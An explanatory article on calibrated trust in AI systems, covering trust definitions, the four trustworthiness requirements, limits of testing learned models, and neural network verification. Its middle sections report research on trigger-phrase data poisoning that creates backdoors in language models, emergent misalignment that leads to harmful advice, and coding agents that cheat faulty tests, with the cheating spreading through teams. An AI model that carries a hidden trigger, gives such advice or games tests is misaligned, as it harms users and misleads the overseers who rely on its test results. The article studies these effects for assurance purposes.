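# Calibrated trust in AI systems: transparency, explainability, fairness and human oversight

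## Trust, trustworthiness and the four requirements

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how trustworthy something is. The idea comes from research on how to help operators of automated equipment, such as autopilots and factory controls, decide when to rely on the machine and when to step in. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that learn from data to make predictions or recommend decisions. Governments, companies and researchers commonly ask for such systems to be transparent, explainable, fair and subject to human oversight, and they often give trust as the reason. It is hard to tell whether these four requirements lead people to trust AI systems the right amount, partly because people use the word "trust" for several different things.

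Suppose a doctor reads chest scans with an AI program that marks suspicious spots. The program works very well on scans from the hospital's new machine but badly on scans from an old portable one, which the program's developers never tested. The doctor's trust is her expectation that the program will point out what matters, in a situation where a missed tumour could kill a patient. The program's trustworthiness is the degree to which it does what the situation requires, which is high on the new machine and low on the old one. Her reliance is her observable behaviour, such as accepting a mark or passing over a scan that the program left unmarked. Her trust is calibrated if she expects a lot of the program on the new machine and little on the old one. If she expects middling performance on both, she trusts it too little on the new machine and too much on the old one, even though her expectation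 may be about right on average.

People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. A doctor with sixty scans left at the end of a shift may accept a program's marks even though she doubts them, while a colleague who trusts the program may skip it because opening it takes longer than looking at the scan unaided. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which most later work builds, explains this difference with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in her own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

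Appropriate reliance therefore has its own standard. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, applies it to each output, so that the user adopts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. This count measures reliance directly, but trust can only be inferred from it.

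### From trust in people to trust in machines

The most widely used definition of trust concerns people and comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so she runs little risk and doesn't need trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't lead employees to trust him with it.

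Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three perceived qualities in the other party. Ability is skill in the domain at hand, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person accepts. Ability carries over easily to software, but benevolence and integrity do not. A program that reads scans has no good or ill will towards the doctor, and Mayer and colleagues were describing a party that the trusting person sees as acting of its own will.

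Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent may be a person or an automated system. They replace the three personal qualities with three kinds of information about the automation. Performance covers what it does and how reliably. Process covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Lee and See prefer "attitude" to "willingness" because workload and other factors also affect what people intend and do. If trust were defined as an intention or an action, nobody could tell whether a lack of trust or one of these other factors made an operator switch the machine off.

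The most explicit definitions come from Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper connected with a seminar at Dagstuhl, the German centre for computer science. All three of their definitions refer to a user *u*, a system *s* and a scenario *r*:

- Trust is the state of mind in which *u* expects *s* to behave as it should in *r*, where *r* carries some risk and uncertainty.
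- A system *s* is trustworthy in *r* when it satisfies the requirements that *u* has for *r*. It is trustworthy without qualification when this holds in every scenario within its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its makers intend it.
- The trust of *u* in *s* in *r* is calibrated when it matches the actual level of trustworthiness of *s* in *r*. Trust in the system as a whole is calibrated when this holds for all users and all scenarios.

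The last clause is so demanding that probably no real system meets it, so the version for one user and one scenario is more practical. The scheme also lacks a scale. A system either satisfies its requirements or doesn't, but calibration compares *levels*, so somebody has to supply a measure, such as the share of scans on which the program does what the hospital needs. This requires requirements precise enough to check. Liebherr and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that systems that learn from data typically come with little specification and that any measurement of trustworthiness can be only as precise as the requirements behind it.

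### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See drew a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (over-trust), and falls short of it below (under-trust, which they called distrust). They added two distinctions that a single trust score doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A doctor who trusts an excellent program barely more than a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows differences between functions and changes over time. A program may be good at finding nodules and poor at finding fractures, and its performance on either may drop when the images come from a different machine.

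The two sides of the diagonal correspond to two failures that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had named misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people leave tasks to a machine that cannot handle them. Disuse is the rejection of a capable machine. Lee and See gave examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A campaign to raise trust might have helped in the paper mills, but it would have made matters worse on the *Royal Majesty*.

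Under-trust also does less visible harm. Liebherr and colleagues mention operators who micromanage a system that could do the work, which adds to their own load and defeats the purpose of having the system. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is in use, observes that proposed remedies have focused on disuse, and that methods for reducing reliance developed largely outside research on trust. The focus on disuse may arise because buyers and makers notice an unused product sooner than an over-used one, but this is a guess.

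That imbalance matters if over-trust tends to build up by itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify "calibration debt". It proposes that every satisfactory use slightly increases reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. This could happen even though, in experiments that Liebherr and colleagues review, trust fell more sharply after a drop in reliability than it rose after an equal improvement. A single failure can greatly reduce trust and still do little to correct it over a year in which the user notices no others.

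Wary people are not necessarily better at catching automation failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. One experiment is weak evidence, but the result fits the view in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) that what matters is whether users recognise reliable and unreliable situations and adapt, not whether their average level of trust changes.

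### Trust with the right cause

Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. Two doctors might both trust a program that marks suspicious areas on scans exactly as much as it deserves, one because she has compared its marks with biopsy results for a year, the other because of its clean screen layout. If an update then damages the program, the first doctor will see the marks diverge from the biopsy results and trust it less. The second will still trust it as much as before, which is now far too much.

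In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust as *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise, even if the system never fails. Trust based on a good interface is their example of unwarranted trust. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a well-funded developer can afford both, but the interface does not make the predictions right. They cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

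The definition also provides a way to test how much of people's trust is warranted. An experimenter measures their trust, makes the system worse or better or replaces it with an oracle that is always right, and then measures their trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues treat "warranted" and "calibrated" trust as nearly the same, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* likewise describes calibrated trust as trust caused by trustworthiness. It seems better to distinguish them, because either can hold without the other. The second doctor's trust was calibrated but unwarranted. Trust can also be warranted but uncalibrated, as when it responds to the quality of a system but starts so high that it remains excessive after every correction. Calibrated trust is worth having either way, but being warranted gives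 it some chance of staying calibrated after the system's next update.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two possible right causes of trust. *Intrinsic* trust arises when a user understands how the system reasons and finds that this fits her idea of good reasoning, much as patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust is based on behaviour, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. It depends on the evaluation as much as on the system, because a record on one kind of case supports trust in another kind only if the two are alike. The scan program's excellent results on the new machine therefore do not justify trusting it on the portable one.

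They also argue that trust is always trust in a particular "contract", meaning something specific that the system must do or respect. Giving correct answers is one contract, and not discriminating by race is another. A person can sensibly trust a system on the first but distrust it on the second.

### The four requirements and their two roles

The best-known list of what people might trust an AI system to do is European. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the group presented after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments, set out seven requirements:

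1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The guidelines were ethical advice, and binding law came later with the EU AI Act. Liebherr and colleagues note criticism that the guidelines' ethical basis makes them hard to apply in settings such as corporate governance, but also find considerable agreement on the main principles across other frameworks.

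Transparency, explainability, fairness and human oversight all come from this list. The guidelines and many later writers place explainability under transparency, but the two are different. Transparency means that information about a system's data, purpose, tests, limits and use is available. The doctor can read this information before she opens her first scan. Explainability means that she can be given an understandable account of why the program marked a particular spot on a particular scan. Fairness means that a system does not treat people or groups differently without justification, and it has several formal definitions that can conflict.

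Human oversight means that a person can watch a system, judge its outputs, and intervene or stop it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from human agency, the much broader idea that people should control the important parts of their own lives. One of the paper's examples of oversight is a physician who reviews the diagnoses an AI system suggests and then decides on treatment.

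The four requirements serve two purposes. Fairness and human oversight are meant to make a system and its use more trustworthy. If the scan program misses more tumours in women than in men, it is less trustworthy for it, and fixing the problem improves the program even if nobody knows about the flaw or the repair. A doctor and the program together are safer than the program alone if the doctor catches its errors. Transparency and explainability mainly help people see how trustworthy the system already is. Publishing the program's error rate on portable scans doesn't change that rate, but it may change how much the doctor expects of the program.

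Calibrated trust requires both making AI systems trustworthy and helping people understand them. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly safe system that nobody understands, which people either accept blindly or reject wholesale. If a system is poor but honestly documented, people should distrust it. Jacovi and colleagues count such well-founded distrust as a success, since people can then work around the flaw.

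The usual frameworks do not separate requirements that make a system trustworthy from those that help people judge whether it is. The European guidelines list transparency as one of seven components of trustworthiness, and *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, found the same emphasis on transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of requirement need different tests. A fairness measure works if the system treats people better, while an explanation works if it brings people's trust closer to the system's real trustworthiness, which sometimes means lowering it. A study that finds only that explanations raised users' trust therefore does not show whether they helped.

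Some measures both make a system more trustworthy and help people judge how far to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, users can tell when to believe the model, which makes it useful in some cases. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a gain in trustworthiness itself. Developers can make a similar gain by using explanations to find and fix faults. Published fairness test results for each group help people judge how far to trust the system for that group. Human oversight depends on well-calibrated trust and also helps people achieve it. A doctor who checks a program's work learns where it fails, but one who already trusts it too much will hardly check. Liebherr and colleagues list neglected oversight among the consequences of over-trust.

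*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes three groups whose trust is at stake: users, who work with a system knowingly; subjects, whom its outputs affect; and controllers, who build, buy, monitor or regulate it. In the hospital, these are the doctor, the patient, and the management or the regulator. The patient usually cannot switch the program off, and may care less about how it works than about why it reached a decision about her. Controllers apply formal criteria, and Knowles and colleagues warn that these may not match what users and subjects look for. For example, ordinary people's ideas of fairness do not always agree with the statistical definitions. Since Liebherr and colleagues define trustworthiness by the user's requirements, the same program can be trustworthy by the hospital's standards but not by the patient's.

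## Why data, complexity and emergent behaviour defeat older methods of assurance

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system has a required property, and engineers had reliable ways of doing it long before systems learned from data. For example, a hospital might use a program to calculate the dose of a drug from a patient's weight. A pharmacist specifies 15 milligrams per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. A programmer then writes a line of code that multiplies the weight by 15 and returns the result or 1,000, whichever is smaller. A colleague checks the line against the specification and sees that they agree. Testers try a few weights on either side of 66.7 kilograms, where the upper limit starts to apply. A few are enough because the code uses one formula for all lighter patients and a fixed dose for all heavier ones.

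For software that could kill people, engineers sometimes add a mathematical proof that covers every input. The proof for the dose program is short, since the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed 1,000 if one of them is 1,000. The program then becomes part of a larger system, perhaps with a pump and a patient database. Engineers test each part alone, then together, and expect the whole to do what the parts and their connections imply.

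Safety engineers have industry standards for assurance, including DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars. Rueß (2022) points out in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current practice handles only systems that operate in well-defined surroundings and are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. It also usually keeps a human operator ready to take over, as airline pilots can from an autopilot. A program that learns to read chest scans and a group of AI systems that write code together both fall outside this practice.

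### Examples instead of a specification

Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a tumour looks like, so the developers of a scan-reading program use examples instead of a specification. They collect scans that doctors have labelled and adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. Unlike the pharmacist's specification, which gave the right dose for every possible weight, the labels give the right answer only for the scans collected. Many different rules fit those examples, and the developers don't choose which one the program ends up with.

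Faults in the examples therefore become faults in the program's behaviour. If the examples include no scans of children, nothing in them determines what the program will do with a child's scan. False correlations are harder to spot. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so a program could score well by treating the look of a portable image as a sign of disease, but this would not help it tell which of two bedridden patients has a tumour. The program can also learn past discrimination from the labels. A reviewer could not find any of these faults by comparing the program with its specification, because the examples are the specification and the program agrees with them.

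An attacker can also add faulty examples on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Language models are exposed to this because they learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

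With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. These models were small by current standards, and gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it complied with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. A model poisoned in this way can pass any number of tests that do not contain the trigger, and testers do not know what the trigger is.

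### What a clean test record shows

Without a specification to check the program against, developers depend heavily on testing. The arithmetic of testing is demanding even when everything goes well. Suppose a program fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

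(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A hospital that takes 100 scans a day would need 300 days to collect that many, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a program that fails once in 100,000 cases has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000. If the developers then retrain the program, they have a different program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

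The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the program will meet in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Suppose the scan program is right on 99% of scans from the hospital's new machine and 70% of scans from the portable one. If portable scans make up 5% of the test, the program scores 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 97.6%. On a ward where 40% of scans are portable, the same program is right 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 70% = 87.4% of the time. Its error rate on the ward is about five times its error rate on the test, although the program has not changed.

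A larger test doesn't remove this problem. If only 1% of 30,000 failure-free trials, or 300, used portable scans, the overall bound is 1 in 10,000, but the bound for portable scans alone is 3/300, or 1 in 100. On the ward with 40% portable scans, the overall failure rate could therefore be about 0.4%, which is 40 times the test's overall bound. Testers can correct for this if they know which cases are rare in the test and common in use, but often they don't. Conditions also change after the test. Liebherr and colleagues mention repairs and ageing sensors among the things that alter how trustworthy a system is over its lifetime.

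Testers of ordinary software can try one input and draw conclusions about similar ones, because they can see from the code that it treats them alike. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how far this holds for language models. The researchers wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each, then put all 544 to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try but only 63.0% of the time by this stricter measure.

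The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. It gave 16 right answers in a row 92.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 70% expected if its errors had fallen at random, so its errors must cluster on particular questions. They clustered less by kind of question than one might expect. When one of the top 12 models made any error on a set of four versions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A tester who tried only one of those three would have missed the problem.

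Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were preparing the exam, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did relatively badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A user who judges a model's reliability by how hard a task feels may therefore trust it too much on tasks where it is weak.

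### Networks that nobody can read or fully check

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, then adds up the results and a constant. The unit is "on" and outputs the total if that total is positive; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The fixed numbers are the parameters that training adjusted, and anyone with a copy of the network can inspect them all.

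Reading a network's parameters does not reveal a rule in the way that reading the dose program does. No single parameter means "tumour" or "never exceed 1,000". Each one usually affects many outputs, by an amount that depends on which other units are on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, states the problem as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Hinton and others described in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units. Researchers have since found some single units with a recognisable function, such as tracking quotation marks or brackets. But a network can also contain information that plays no part in its answers, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from its presence.

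A tiny network shows why testing and proof become difficult too. Its only input, *x*, lies between 0 and 4. One unit computes *x* − 1 and the other 3 − *x*, each giving zero instead of a negative result, and the network outputs their sum. When *x* is below 1, only the second unit's result is positive, so the output is 3 − *x*. Between 1 and 3, both are positive and the output is always 2. Above 3, only the first is positive, so the output is *x* − 1. Proving that the output never exceeds 3 means checking three straight lines at their ends, whereas the dose program needed only two such checks.

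A network with *n* units that can each be on or off has up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, each with its own formula. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real number is often smaller because some patterns cannot occur. In the tiny network, for example, the two units are never both off. Even so, there can be far too many patterns for anyone to check one by one, or to test one input from each.

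Better bookkeeping is unlikely to solve this in general. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network. But finding an input that breaks the rule, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem in a large class that includes many logic and scheduling puzzles. Nobody knows a method that solves these problems quickly in every case, and the time that known methods take can grow exponentially with the number of units.

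The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, but large language models have billions of parameters. A bigger obstacle may be that a proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance, using the distances and speeds of the two aircraft. They can't write one that defines which arrangements of pixels are tumours, so even a perfect verification tool couldn't prove that the scan program does its main task correctly.

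### Behaviour that tests of the parts do not predict

When engineers change one part of an ordinary program, they can usually work out which other parts the change could affect, and test those. Language models are harder to separate into parts in this way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

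How often it happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same sort of code presented as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The apparent intention behind the examples made the difference, and a reviewer who checked only the code would have had no reason to expect that.

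Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and mathematics. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They also looked for changes inside the model and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that the model had already learned from its original training text to imitate unpleasant characters, and that the bad advice made it act like one of them.

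Nadaf found further support for this explanation in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Blocking a similar internal structure throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding the structure to a model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, misaligned answers were no more common than after fine-tuning on the educational version, so the experiment did not reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues reported.

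The effect is real but uneven. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another, though the low figure may reflect a fine-tuning method that changed only some parts of that model. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced a score of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the best-known test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change.

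The source of the examples also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, whereas artificial questions and answers based on the same pages did. Ordinary web text may therefore be less risky than the synthetic examples used in most of these experiments. There is less agreement on how easily developers can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress it fully in one model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in another model, but most of that recovery disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length.

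### Groups of agents

AI agents are models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction, and they increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to examine whether tests of single agents predict what teams do. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The agents were instructed not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

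When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

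Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. The size of the group did not cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 that started with an empty record.

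These experiments made cheating tempting, because honest work could never pass. Fourteen of the 17 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating does not spread in every team, but anyone who used the 7% rate for single agents to predict cheating in a team of the same model could have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

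### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Developers would also like to use tests of small models to predict what larger ones will do. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent from smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example of these "emergent abilities". If the jumps are real, tests of a small model may not reveal what a larger one can do.

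Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a hidden score that rises smoothly while the recorded result switches from fail to pass.

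Smoother measures do not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two large multiple-choice exams, both accuracy and the probability a model gave to the correct answer began to improve only once the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Under that test, four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing an emergent ability, despite the jump at the end.

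Each side is probably right about some abilities. The distinction often makes little difference to someone who relies on a model, because a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit is still wrong. It matters more to developers, who can predict a jump if they can measure a smooth improvement behind it, but who may learn where a threshold is only after a model has crossed it.

### Which requirements are at risk

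Learning from data threatens fairness most directly. If a group of patients is rare in the examples, the program can serve them badly and still have an excellent average score, as with the portable scans. Learning from data also weakens transparency. A published accuracy of 97.6% may be correct for the test, but it would mislead a ward where the program is right 87.4% of the time. Developers also can't disclose poisoned examples that they don't know about.

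Complexity is mainly a problem for explainability. If developers cannot say what rule the network follows, they need another method to explain a particular output, and that explanation may not match what actually produced it. This also affects human oversight, because a doctor who cannot interpret the system's mark on a scan can do little except accept it, ignore it or examine the scan from scratch.

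Emergent behaviour is most dangerous for human oversight, because people tend to watch for the failures they expect. Someone who supervises a coding model has no obvious reason to check its medical advice after an update to its programming skills. A person supervising a team of agents may reject every bad piece of work and still miss its influence on the agents that have read it. Emergent behaviour can also undermine transparency, because a developer may publish accurate test results for a single agent that are a poor guide to how a team of them will behave.

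## New methods for guaranteeing how a system behaves

Engineers cannot prove that a program finds tumours, but they can prove narrower claims, such as that a slight change in a scan's brightness will never make a particular mark disappear. They can also watch for scans unlike those the program learned from, search for failures before release, and set out their evidence in an argument that others can challenge. Each method depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

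### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification starts from a trained network, a range of inputs and a rule about the outputs. A successful proof shows that the rule holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tried.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, replaces each number in the calculation with the lowest and highest values it could take. Take again the tiny two-unit network, which adds *x* − 1 and 3 − *x* and counts negative results as zero. Suppose that a total above 2.5 sets off an alarm. At *x* = 2 the total is 2, so there is no alarm. An engineer wants to know whether this still holds if the sensor that measures *x* is off by up to 0.2:

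- *x* lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
- *x* − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- 3 − *x* also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The total therefore lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and no reading in the range can set off the alarm.

If the sensor may be off by 0.3, each unit lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the bounds on the total widen to 1.4 and 2.6. The proof now fails, although the true total is exactly 2 for every value of *x* in this range. It fails because the method allows for both units being 1.3 at once, which cannot happen. When *x* − 1 is 1.3, *x* is 2.3 and 3 − *x* is 0.7. So a failed proof does not mean that the network breaks the rule.

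One remedy is to split the range and bound each piece separately. When *x* is between 1.7 and 2, the total lies between 1.7 and 2.3. The same bounds hold when *x* is between 2 and 2.3, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of fixed numbers. Both units are on throughout this range, so the total is (*x* − 1) + (3 − *x*), which equals 2. When a unit could be either on or off, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. Researchers call this linear bound propagation, and the best current tools combine it with splitting.

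Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of every input to a network with *n* inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. For larger networks, tools often split instead on whether particular units are on or off, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

An annual competition tests what these techniques can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving that the rule held in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. This success rate makes the tools look better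 than they are, because a set of problems entered the main track only if at least half the participants voted for it.

The networks for aircraft collision avoidance had about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, while several image classifiers had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The largest network had 138 million, but inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool verified it. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to verify. The two image-reading transformers in one set had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. These transformers classified about 60% of their test images correctly.

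Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Kaulen trained six image classifiers so that tools could prove their answers stable. One, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. A verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under every such change, and it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. When Kaulen trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, it classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%.

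A proof can also be wrong because the tool that produced it has a bug. One tool in the competition returned 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. The runner-up returned none, although its developers had built it in two months, largely by having an AI model write the code. To catch bugs, the organisers include problems whose answers they already know, and they eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer running the network rounds them. In earlier years, the rules tolerated small violations, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. The 2026 rules no longer let a borderline counterexample overturn another tool's proof.

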